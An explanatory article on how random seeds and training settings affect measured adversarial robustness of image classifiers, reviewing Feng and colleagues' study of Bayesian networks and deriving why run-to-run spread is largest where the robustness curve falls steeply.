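# How random seeds and training settings change measured adversarial robustness at small and large attack radii

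## Robust accuracy, attack radius and what differs between two training runs

An image classifier, today nearly always a neural network, assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Adversarial robustness is how well it still classifies pictures correctly when an attacker makes small, deliberate changes to them. Researchers usually measure this as robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy depends on how much the attacker may change each picture. It also depends on the training run, because training again with another random seed or a slightly different setting produces a different network, which can have a very different score.

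### Adversarial examples and the radius

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the pictures.

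A digital picture usually stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Software commonly rescales these to lie between 0 and 1 before the network receives them, so one level on the old scale becomes 1/255, or about 0.004. The panda pattern was faint because it changed the values by only one level. If a pixel in the panda's fur has a red value of 120, an attacker with an allowance of 1/255 can set it anywhere from 119 to 121, and an attacker with 8/255 can set it anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change every value in the picture at once, raising some and lowering others. To keep the picture valid, attack programs clip values that would leave the 0 to 255 scale, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes, so a red value of 3 can drop by at most 3 even when the allowance is 8/255.

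The allowance is the radius, written ε. To compare a change with it one needs a measure of size, and most work on image classifiers uses the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single value:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

Here δ is the list of all changes. Changing every value in a picture by one level gives δ the same size in this norm as changing only one value by one level.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes do damage. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The shift grows with n even though each input still changes by only ε. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so a radius of 1/255 shifts the total by about 12m, and 8/255 shifts it by about 96m. Deep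 networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every change δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. It equals ordinary accuracy at radius zero and never rises as the radius grows. The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the radius. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write this curve as a count of the inputs whose smallest adversarial change exceeds each radius.

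Most papers report one point on that curve, at a radius customary for the dataset.

| Dataset | Pictures | Reference radius (maximum norm) | In levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| FashionMNIST | items of clothing, grey | 0.1 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, colour | 8/255 | 8 |
| ImageNet | photographs in many classes | 4/255 | 4 |

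*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) uses the first three values and explains that they are popular because standard models misclassify almost everything at these radii. The radius should also be small enough to leave the true class unchanged. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking of robust classifiers, relies on this and uses the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet values. A radius above 0.5 is too large for any image, because an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than that can turn the whole image uniform grey.

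### What attacks and verifiers establish

Robust accuracy is defined over every change within the radius, and nobody can try them all. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer. In practice, people run an attack, a program that searches for a harmful change.

The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It works on the loss, a number that is large when the network's output is far from the correct answer. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. FGSM moves every value by the full radius in that direction, once:

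x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

This takes one gradient computation per image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method trades strength for speed. A single long step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction when the loss surface is curved.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. It usually starts from a random point inside the radius. After each step, it moves any value outside the radius back to the edge and recomputes the gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their hardest version for CIFAR-10 took 20 steps of two levels each within a radius of eight.

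PGD still requires the user to choose a step size and a loss, and poor choices make a network look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore combines four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD with different losses; they start with a step of twice the radius and halve it when progress stalls. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. Each attack runs only on the pictures that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers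 the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

Those drops can occur because an attack that fails on a picture may have missed a harmful change. An attack that succeeds proves that such a change exists, so the pictures that survive include all the truly robust ones and possibly some others. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A stronger attack can lower that bound. At a radius of eight levels, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty.

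A verifier instead tries to prove, for one input, that no change within the radius alters the prediction. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's yearly competition in 2026, computes limits on what each layer can output when the input varies within the radius. If the limits are too loose to decide, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tightens them. An attempt can end with a proof, a counterexample, or neither if time runs out (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, gave α,β-CROWN five minutes per input.

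Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions that come with a proof. Some of the undecided inputs may be robust as well, which makes it a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack

Croce and colleagues left lower bounds out of their ranking because these bounds often understate robustness badly, especially for networks not trained for certification. The left-hand inequality also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a verdict on an input extremely close to the limit can be wrong.

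### Ordinary and adversarial training

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of numbers, and training adjusts them step by step so that the loss on a set of labelled examples falls. Someone has to choose several settings, called hyperparameters, beforehand:

- Learning rate: how far each update moves the weights along the gradient.
- Batch size: how many examples the program averages over to compute one update.
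- Epoch: one pass through the whole training set; the number of epochs sets the length of training.
- Weight decay: a pull towards zero that every update exerts on the weights, in proportion to their size.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, used a typical recipe for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They trained for 500 epochs with a batch size of 512 (about 98 updates per epoch), a maximum learning rate of 0.40 and a weight decay of 0.0005.

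In ordinary training the examples are unmodified (apart from harmless variations such as mirror images). In adversarial training the program first attacks each example within a chosen radius and then updates the weights on the result. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as two nested problems, where θ stands for the weights:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is the attack, for which they used PGD, and the outer problem is training. Their ordinarily trained MNIST network classified 99.2% of unmodified digits correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM at radius 0.3. With adversarial training, accuracy was 98.8% on unmodified digits and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack they ran. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unmodified images more on CIFAR-10, where their wide network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial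 training. The method is also slow, because seven PGD steps add seven gradient computations to each update.

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each one. Training starts from a prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data, which is often a bell curve around zero whose width depends on the prior variance. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data, in which the probability of a set of weights is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data given those weights. To classify a picture, the program draws many sets of weights from the posterior and averages their predictions (Feng and colleagues drew 100). Nobody can compute the posterior of a neural network exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples whose distribution approaches it, but in practice only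 for networks with at most a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference takes less computation and fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

A computer normally generates random numbers from a fixed formula, and the seed is the number that starts it, so the same seed gives the same sequence. During training, that sequence determines the initial weights, the order of the examples, the random crops and flips applied to them (data augmentation), and which parts of the network dropout switches off at each step. Programs differ in which of these the seed controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), it controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the data order. All three runs therefore saw the examples in the same order, so the paper presents the spread in their results as a lower bound.

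Summers and Dinneen gave each source of randomness its own seed and trained 100 networks per source, varying only that source. The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was 0.23 percentage points for initial weights, 0.25 for data order and 0.23 for augmentation. When all the sources varied at once, it was 0.26, far less than if the effects had been independent. They were not, because training is so unstable that any disturbance, however small, has a similar effect. When Summers and Dinneen changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, the altered network was ten points away from the original after three epochs, and such changes alone produced nearly the full spread in final accuracy.

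Hardware introduces such disturbances even when the seeds are equal. Computers round after each addition, so (a+b)+c can differ from (a+c)+b (*Verde*, 2025). If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 and 4 and then 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Adding 4 to 1,000 first gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and in some operations the order in which they finish changes from one execution to the next. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, trained a small network 1,000 times with identical settings and got 1,000 different sets of weights. Programmers can force a fixed order on one type of processor, though this reduced speed by around 15%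 in Summers and Dinneen's case. Results can still differ between types of processor because they divide the work differently (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024).

How much this affects a score is less clear. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, hardware effects alone gave a standard deviation of 0.22 points, as much as a new seed. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, found a much smaller effect in image generators. Their 24 trainings with equal seeds ended with weights typically 5 to 6% apart, but the standard deviation of the quality score was only 0.047, compared with 0.438 when the seeds varied. Neither group measured robust accuracy. Even a finished network can give different outputs on different machines. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, fixed the prompt and seed for six image generators and found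 that changing the processor or the number of pictures computed together usually changed the picture, while exact repeats matched bit for bit.

### Standard deviation and range

Papers report the spread between runs as a standard deviation or a range, which are easily confused. The standard deviation is roughly how far a run's score typically is from the mean. For R runs with scores aᵢ and mean ā, it is the square root of Σ(aᵢ − ā)²/(R − 1). The range is the highest score minus the lowest.

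Adding a run can widen the range of scores but never narrow it. If scores are normally distributed, the expected range is about 1.7 standard deviations for three runs, 3.1 for ten, 3.9 for 25 and 4.5 for 50. Published results are close to these values. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 generators with different seeds, and their average scores ran from 33.75 to 35.42, a range of 3.8 standard deviations. Le and Cao cite an experiment by Picard with 50 seeds on ImageNet, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a range of 0.5. A range from three runs is therefore not directly comparable with a range from fifty, even if the underlying variation is identical.

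The standard deviation does not tend to grow in this way, but a handful of runs gives a poor estimate of it. With 100 runs, Summers and Dinneen could estimate theirs to within about 0.02 points, a tenth of its value. With three runs, the uncertainty is close to half the standard deviation.

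## The study that compared the spread at small and large radii

Feng and colleagues reported in an appendix to *Attacking Bayes* that robust accuracy varied substantially between runs at small radii but hardly at all at the reference radius. The paper appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in April 2024. Its main question was whether Bayesian neural networks are inherently robust, meaning robust without adversarial training or any other defence.

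Bayesian neural networks might be expected to resist adversarial attacks because an attacker has to fool the average prediction of many sampled networks. Disagreement among the sampled networks might also reveal that an image has been altered. Several groups had reported such robustness, and others had begun to treat it as well known. Feng and colleagues checked the published code for four of these papers, found errors in how the networks had been tested, and then trained their own networks.

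### Networks, inference methods and attacks

The study used two architectures. The smaller was a four-layer convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across the picture. It had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, and two fully connected layers. The larger was ResNet-18, an 18-layer network in which some connections skip over layers. Both were trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but only ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10.

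Feng and colleagues compared ordinarily trained networks with Bayesian ones, for which they used four inference methods:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the gold standard for approximating the posterior, but Feng and colleagues could afford it only for a CNN.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random share of a network's units during training (10% here) and goes on doing so at test time. Each pass then uses a slightly different network, and the program averages the passes.
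- Parameter-space variational inference (PSVI) fits a separate bell curve to every weight, as if the weights were independent of one another.
- Function-space variational inference (FSVI) works with the distribution over the functions that the network can compute, where PSVI works with the weights themselves.

Feng and colleagues ran FGSM and a 40-step PGD attack, assuming an attacker who knew the whole network and could sample from its posterior. At each step, they drew ten sets of weights, averaged the predictions and followed the gradient of the loss on that average. They did not run AutoAttack because PGD had already broken every Bayesian network.

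### Accuracy at the reference radii

On unmodified pictures the CNNs were all about equally good, with 99.2 to 99.4% correct on MNIST and 92.3 to 93.0% on FashionMNIST. Under attack at the reference radii (0.3 and 0.1) they scored as follows, in per cent:

| CNN trained with | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, FGSM | FashionMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.44 ± 0.58 | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 32.79 ± 0.83 | 6.73 ± 0.30 |
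| Dropout | 10.19 ± 1.51 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 18.45 ± 2.78 | 5.37 ± 0.14 |
| PSVI | 2.60 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 13.95 ± 0.88 | 5.50 ± 0.14 |
| FSVI | 41.94 ± 1.82 | 0.60 ± 0.06 | 23.93 ± 1.87 | 5.45 ± 0.28 |
| Ordinary training | 37.18 ± 1.87 | 1.10 ± 0.31 | 34.73 ± 0.62 | 8.02 ± 0.23 |

Feng and colleagues do not explain the figures after the ± sign or give the number of runs. The figures are presumably standard deviations between runs, but they could be standard errors, which would be smaller for the same data.

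Under PGD, every network scored below the 10% accuracy expected from random guessing. The ordinary network was slightly more accurate than all the Bayesian ones on both datasets, but Feng and colleagues saw no significant difference. On FashionMNIST, its lead over HMC was 1.3 points, which is large next to the ± values of 0.23 and 0.30, but both networks misclassified more than 90% of the images. The attacks could probably have lowered accuracy further, since Feng and colleagues had not tuned them to reduce it to zero.

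The HMC row needs some caution. According to the paper, the HMC network has only about 100,000 weights, but the layers listed for the four-layer CNN add up to more than 400,000, so the HMC network may have been smaller than the others in the table. The paper also gives two different figures for the HMC network's accuracy on unmodified MNIST digits, 99.26% in the main results and about 96% in an appendix.

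The same methods at the same radii differ much more under FGSM than under PGD. On MNIST, the five scores range from 2.60 to 41.94% under FGSM, a spread of 39 points, compared with 0.6 points under PGD. The figures after the ± are often larger too. For the ResNet-18 trained with PSVI on FashionMNIST, Feng and colleagues measured 16.86 ± 5.64 under FGSM and 4.32 ± 0.10 under PGD. A large radius is therefore not enough to make results agree, because the attack must also be strong enough to bring nearly every network's score close to zero.

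Another experiment in the paper shows the same thing with a different measure. Feng and colleagues tested whether networks could identify kinds of images absent from their training, such as clothing for a network trained on digits, by rejecting the images they were most uncertain about. The score was accuracy averaged over all rejection rates, and it cannot fall below 12.5% in this test. For the FSVI network trained on MNIST, the score was 60.00 ± 11.80 under FGSM attacks and 15.45 ± 0.01 under PGD attacks.

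On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 4.23 ± 0.17% for dropout, 5.18 ± 0.27% for FSVI and 5.25 ± 2.27% for PSVI. PSVI does not fit the pattern, because its ± is more than eight times as large as either of the others. A single unusual run could be responsible. For example, three runs with scores of 3.94, 3.94 and 7.87 have a mean of 5.25 and a standard deviation of 2.27. A misprint is less likely, because the PSVI networks also had an unusually large spread in average negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes. On a mixture of clean and PGD-attacked images, it was 10.18 ± 1.38 for PSVI and 10.18 ± 0.09 for FSVI. So even at a reference radius, with a 40-step attack, runs can differ by a large amount relative to their score.

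### The appendix on smaller radii

For the appendix, Feng and colleagues drew robustness curves under PGD from radius zero up to each reference radius. They varied the prior variance, the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of epochs. At every radius they marked the highest and lowest robust accuracy and shaded the band between them. The bands were wide at small radii. At the largest radius the settings made a negligible difference because all the networks were vulnerable there.

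There are five such plots, two for the CNN (MNIST and FashionMNIST) and three for ResNet-18 (MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10). Each has one band for ordinary training, one for PSVI and one for FSVI. Feng and colleagues found no marked advantage for the Bayesian networks at small radii. This finding does not cover dropout or HMC, the method that comes closest to the true posterior, because the plots omit both.

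Feng and colleagues showed the bands only in plots and did not tabulate their widths, so we cannot say, for example, how many percentage points separated the best and worst CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. They also gave only a base configuration for each network, without listing the other values they tried. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the base configuration was 200 epochs, a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.005 and no weight decay, with a prior variance of 1 for PSVI and 100,000 for FSVI. The range of values they tried matters because varying the learning rate by a factor of two may well give a much narrower band than varying it by a factor of a hundred.

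The bands also do not separate the causes of the variation. Feng and colleagues attribute it to both seeds and hyperparameters in the text, but the captions mention only hyperparameters. The plots do not show how wide the bands would be if only the seed changed, or which of the four settings had the largest effect. Finding out would require varying one factor at a time, as Summers and Dinneen did for the sources of randomness in ordinary accuracy. The comparison between methods is not quite even, since an ordinary network has no prior variance to adjust and its band can reflect at most three of the settings.

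The plots also don't show whether a network that does well at one small radius does well at the next, because the upper edge of a band at 2/255 may belong to one run and the upper edge at 4/255 to another. Someone choosing between two trained networks would want to know this.

### Does the variation explain the custom of one large radius?

Feng and colleagues suggest that the variation at small radii "may explain the community's preference" for a larger, standardised radius. This is a plausible explanation for why the custom has lasted. If a new seed can reverse the ranking of two methods at 2/255, other groups will struggle to reproduce the result, whereas at 8/255 anyone who repeats the experiment with ordinarily trained networks will get almost the same answer.

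But they offer no historical evidence for this suggestion, and earlier in the paper they give a different reason, that standard models fail completely at the customary radii. These radii are therefore a natural test for a defence, because a network that still classifies many pictures correctly has achieved something that ordinary training does not. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 and 8/255 in this way in 2017. This second explanation works even if nobody had noticed the spread between runs.

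The close agreement at large radii is also of limited use. When all the ordinarily trained networks score around 5%, small differences between them mean little, and the scores don't reveal a real difference at smaller radii. For certified accuracy, the relevant radii are small because, as Feng and colleagues note, the available guarantees hold only for changes much smaller than the customary ones.

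The appendix includes no adversarially trained networks. Their accuracy at the reference radius is far from zero, so agreement among ordinary networks at that radius is no reason to expect agreement among adversarially trained ones.

### Later work on Bayesian robustness

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025) presents the main opposing view, still finding Bayesian networks more robust than ordinary ones. Feng and colleagues had criticised earlier tests by some of the same researchers. The article is not a reply to that criticism, since the journal accepted it in March 2024, a month before *Attacking Bayes* appeared.

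Part of Bortolussi and colleagues' case is mathematical. Real pictures occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, since a random combination nearly always looks like noise. Suppose a network has zero loss everywhere on this surface. Moving along the surface then cannot raise the loss, so any gradient must point away from it. They prove that, for an infinitely wide network, every set of weights has a counterpart with the same loss and the opposite gradient away from the surface. A Bayesian network averages over both, and they show that the average gradient in these directions is zero. A gradient-based attack then has no gradient to follow, even if it could easily fool each sampled network separately.

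The proof requires infinite width, unlimited data and a flat surface. Feng and colleagues do not dispute it, but doubt that it describes the networks people train. Bortolussi and colleagues themselves acknowledge that FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a gradient close to zero can still guide an effective attack if its signs carry information.

Bortolussi and colleagues also tested finite networks with a single hidden layer of 512 units, and found the Bayesian ones generally more robust under three gradient-based attacks (FGSM, 15-step PGD and Carlini–Wagner). The attack radius was 0.1 for MNIST, a third of the reference radius for that dataset, and 0.05 for FashionMNIST, half the reference radius. Both radii fall within the range that Feng and colleagues covered in their appendix, and both groups tested PSVI, so they disagree about PSVI at small radii. However, they used different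 networks and attacks. Bortolussi and colleagues averaged the gradients of the sampled networks, which Feng and colleagues consider weaker than attacking the averaged prediction. The two groups' results for HMC don't directly conflict, because Feng and colleagues published no HMC curve at small radii. They do cite a 2021 thesis in which Arno Blaas observed no difference in robustness between an HMC network and an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

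Bortolussi and colleagues also varied hyperparameters on a much larger scale, training more than 1,000 Bayesian networks with HMC and PSVI and comparing them with ordinary networks of the same architectures. Among the HMC networks, the more accurate ones tended to be more robust to FGSM, whereas accurate ordinary networks tended to be less robust. The trend was less clear on FashionMNIST, and the PSVI networks showed a weak trend in the same direction as the ordinary networks. The results show how accuracy and robustness vary together within each method, but they are a poor basis for ranking the methods because Bortolussi and colleagues chose a different radius for each one, according to its average robustness, and measured the change in predicted probabilities instead of robust accuracy. They reused these attack settings with ZOO, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs. ZOO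 was substantially less effective against the Bayesian networks, which is evidence that their robustness doesn't come only from misleading gradients, but the unequal radii make the size of the advantage hard to judge.

Since then, others have mostly sided with Feng and colleagues while treating the matter as unsettled. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, cite them for the conclusion that inherent robustness is "not actually guaranteed", and describe the vulnerability of Bayesian methods as still under debate. They introduce stronger attacks, which can target a Bayesian model's uncertainty as well as its predictions. They plotted performance against the radius and repeated each experiment several times, but the repetitions were meant to capture randomness in the attack, so they do not show how much retraining the model would change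 the curve. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) also calls the debate open. Its experiments use a Bayesian network trained on clean data as the undefended baseline for measuring the benefit of defences.

One later thesis reports the opposite result at small radii. In *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), which is about networks that can recognise the limits of their knowledge, a Bayesian network scored higher than its competitors on MNIST under FGSM when the radius was small, but its score dropped sharply as the radius grew. The thesis illustrates the attack with radii of at most 0.05, a sixth of the reference radius. An advantage at small radii is weak evidence for Bayesian training, because Feng and colleagues found that seeds and settings alone can change the score substantially there, and their own networks differed most under FGSM.

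## Why the spread depends on the radius

Feng and colleagues plotted bands that are wide at small radii and narrow at the reference radius. This pattern follows largely from the definition of robust accuracy and is not specific to Bayesian networks. It depends on how far each test input lies from the nearest point that the model misclassifies, and on how those distances change between runs.

### The robustness curve counts distances

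For one network and one input x, let d(x) be the smallest adversarial change, the size of the smallest change that causes a wrong prediction. It is zero if the network already gets x wrong. An attacker with radius ε can fool the network on x exactly when d(x) is at most ε, so robust accuracy is the share of inputs with larger distances:

S(ε) = share of test inputs with d(x) > ε

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed this curve in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* as a replacement for scores at a single radius, though they plotted the share of errors, which turns it upside down. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) described the curve as the distribution of shortest distances to the network's decision boundaries, the surfaces where its predicted class changes.

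Suppose a test set has ten pictures with distances of 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.2 levels out of 255. The network scores 90% at radius 0, 60% at 1, 20% at 2 and 0% at 4. Suppose also that retraining with another seed makes the nine nonzero distances 15% shorter. The score at a given radius changes only when a distance crosses that radius. The picture at 1.1 moves to 0.935, so accuracy at radius 1 drops to 50%. Accuracy at radius 2 stays at 20%, because the picture at 2.4 only moves to 2.04. Accuracy at radius 4 stays at 0%, because every distance was already below 4.

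With thousands of inputs, the distances form a nearly continuous distribution. Its density at ε is the downward slope of the curve, f(ε) = −S′(ε), so the share of inputs with distances between ε and ε + h is about f(ε) · h when h is small. The steeper the curve is at a radius, the more inputs have distances close to that radius.

### A common shift and a common factor

Suppose first that every distance in one run differs from its value in a typical run by the same amount s. An input then survives radius ε if its typical distance exceeds ε − s, and the run's score is

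S(ε − s) ≈ S(ε) + f(ε) · s

The approximation replaces the curve with its tangent, which works when s is small. Since f(ε) describes the typical run and stays fixed, only s varies:

spread at ε ≈ f(ε) × (standard deviation of s)

If each level near the radius contains 30% of the inputs and s has a standard deviation of a tenth of a level, the scores have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

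Runs may instead differ by a factor c close to 1 that multiplies every distance. An input then survives if its typical distance exceeds ε/c, which gives

S(ε/c) ≈ S(ε) + ε f(ε) · (c − 1)

spread at ε ≈ ε f(ε) × (standard deviation of c)

The extra ε appears because multiplying distances by a factor changes long distances more than short ones. A 10% change shifts a distance of 0.5 levels by 0.05 levels and a distance of 4 levels by 0.4 levels. In both cases, a new seed or setting changes the score only through inputs whose distance is close to ε.

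At radius zero, a factor leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, because zero times c is still zero, but a shift can change it, because a negative s turns correct answers with tiny distances into mistakes. Summers and Dinneen found that ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a percentage point between seeds, so if many inputs lie close to a boundary, any shift can only be small.

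A linear classifier shows how retraining could produce a factor. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds a constant b, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. Göpfert and colleagues give its distances in the maximum norm as

d(x) = |b + w · x| / Σ|wᵢ|

Suppose that some pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every picture. Their weights add nothing to the total for an unmodified picture, and the loss has no gradient with respect to them, so without weight decay they keep their random initial values. They still add to the denominator, because an attacker can brighten those pixels. If the denominator is 300 with one seed and 345 with another, and the runs are otherwise equal, every distance is 13% shorter in the second run although both classify all unmodified pictures alike. (The formula is slightly pessimistic, since it ignores the fact that an attacker cannot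 make a black pixel darker.)

Deep networks are more complicated, but Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) found in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* that a similar ratio works for small changes. A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest score. An input's distance is roughly the gap between its two highest logits divided by the rate at which an attack closes that gap. If the gap is 6 and the attack closes it by 3 per level, the distance is two levels.

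Cubuk and colleagues simplified further by replacing each input's own rate with the average over the dataset. Each network then has a single rate, which acts as a "network-specific rescaling" of the radius, so two networks with the same distribution of gaps differ only by a common factor. On MNIST, the simplified distances still correlated strongly with the measured ones. This supports the approximation within one network, but they did not test whether two runs of the same network differ by a common factor.

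### A worked example

Take an invented network whose robustness curve, with ε in levels out of 255, is

S(ε) = 0.95 exp(−(ε/1.5)²)

Differentiating gives ε f(ε) = 2(ε/1.5)² S(ε). At radius 1, (ε/1.5)² is 0.444 and S is 0.609. If c has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the spread at that radius is 0.15 × 2 × 0.444 × 0.609 = 0.081, or 8.1 percentage points.

| Radius (levels) | Accuracy of typical run (%) | Accuracy if c = 0.85 (%) | Accuracy if c = 1.15 (%) | Spread by the formula (points) |
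|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 92.4 | 91.4 | 93.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 85.0 | 81.5 | 87.3 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 60.9 | 51.4 | 67.9 | 8.1 |
| 1.5 | 34.9 | 23.8 | 44.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 16.1 | 8.1 | 24.8 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The columns for c = 0.85 and c = 1.15 use S(ε/c) itself, not the tangent. If half of all runs had c = 0.85 and half had c = 1.15, the true standard deviation would be half the difference between these columns, which is 8.3 points at radius 1 and 10.4 at radius 1.5. The formula is therefore accurate enough here.

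The spread rises until radius 1.5 and then falls. A common shift produces a similar rise and fall. If the shift has a standard deviation of 0.1 levels, the spread is 2.1 points at radius 0.25, 5.4 at 1, 2.9 at 2 and less than 0.1 at 4. The spread from the shift peaks at a radius of about 1.06, where the curve is steepest.

The claim that measured robustness varies more at small radii therefore holds for this network when comparing radius 1 with radius 8, but not when comparing 0.25 with 2. It holds when the smaller radius is where the curve is falling and the larger one is past the fall.

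### Where real curves fall

The invented curve is similar to measured ones. Risse and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional layers and measured robust accuracies of 40% at 1/255, 1% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. The invented network is more accurate at 1/255, but both curves are close to zero by 4/255, half the reference radius.

Close to zero, real curves probably fall faster than the invented one. Cubuk and colleagues measured how much accuracy linear classifiers and deep networks lost to FGSM and PGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The loss grew as a power of the radius, with an exponent between 0.9 and 1.3, whereas the exponent in the invented example is 2 at first. When the loss is proportional to the radius, ε f(ε) equals the accuracy lost so far, so a factor with a standard deviation of 15% gives a spread of 15% of that loss. At a fifth of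 one level, which is a twentieth of the reference radius, the ImageNet networks had already lost 10 to 25 points, which would mean a spread of roughly 1.5 to 4 points.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured the distances themselves, using a verifier to find the largest radius at which it could prove the prediction safe for each of about 100 test images per network. For 11 of 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the distance follows a bell curve. A test on 100 images can easily miss moderate departures from that shape, and an earlier group had reported normal distributions for some networks. The log-normal case is still useful because the result is simple. Multiplying every distance by a common factor shifts the bell curve along the logarithmic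 axis without changing its shape, and the spread is largest at the median distance and equal at half and twice the median. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5 and c again varies by 15%, the spread is 12 points at the median, 4.6 at half or twice the median and 0.3 at four times the median.

The reference radius for MNIST, 0.3, is large on this scale. Bosman and colleagues report that at a radius of 0.04, less than a seventh of that, two of their networks were provably robust on 66% and 49% of the training images that the networks classified correctly.

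Le and Cao provide direct evidence that the spread rises and then falls as the radius grows. Their ten MNIST networks differed only in their seed, and certified accuracy varied most at the middle of three radii, where its mean was 54%.

Adversarial training moves the fall of the curve outwards. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same 50-layer architecture. They measured changes in the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and adversarial training had used a radius of 0.5 in that norm. Their estimates rest on 100 test images:

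| Radius (Euclidean norm) | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 90.8 |
| 0.1 | 51.4 | 86.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 79.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 65.4 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 36.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

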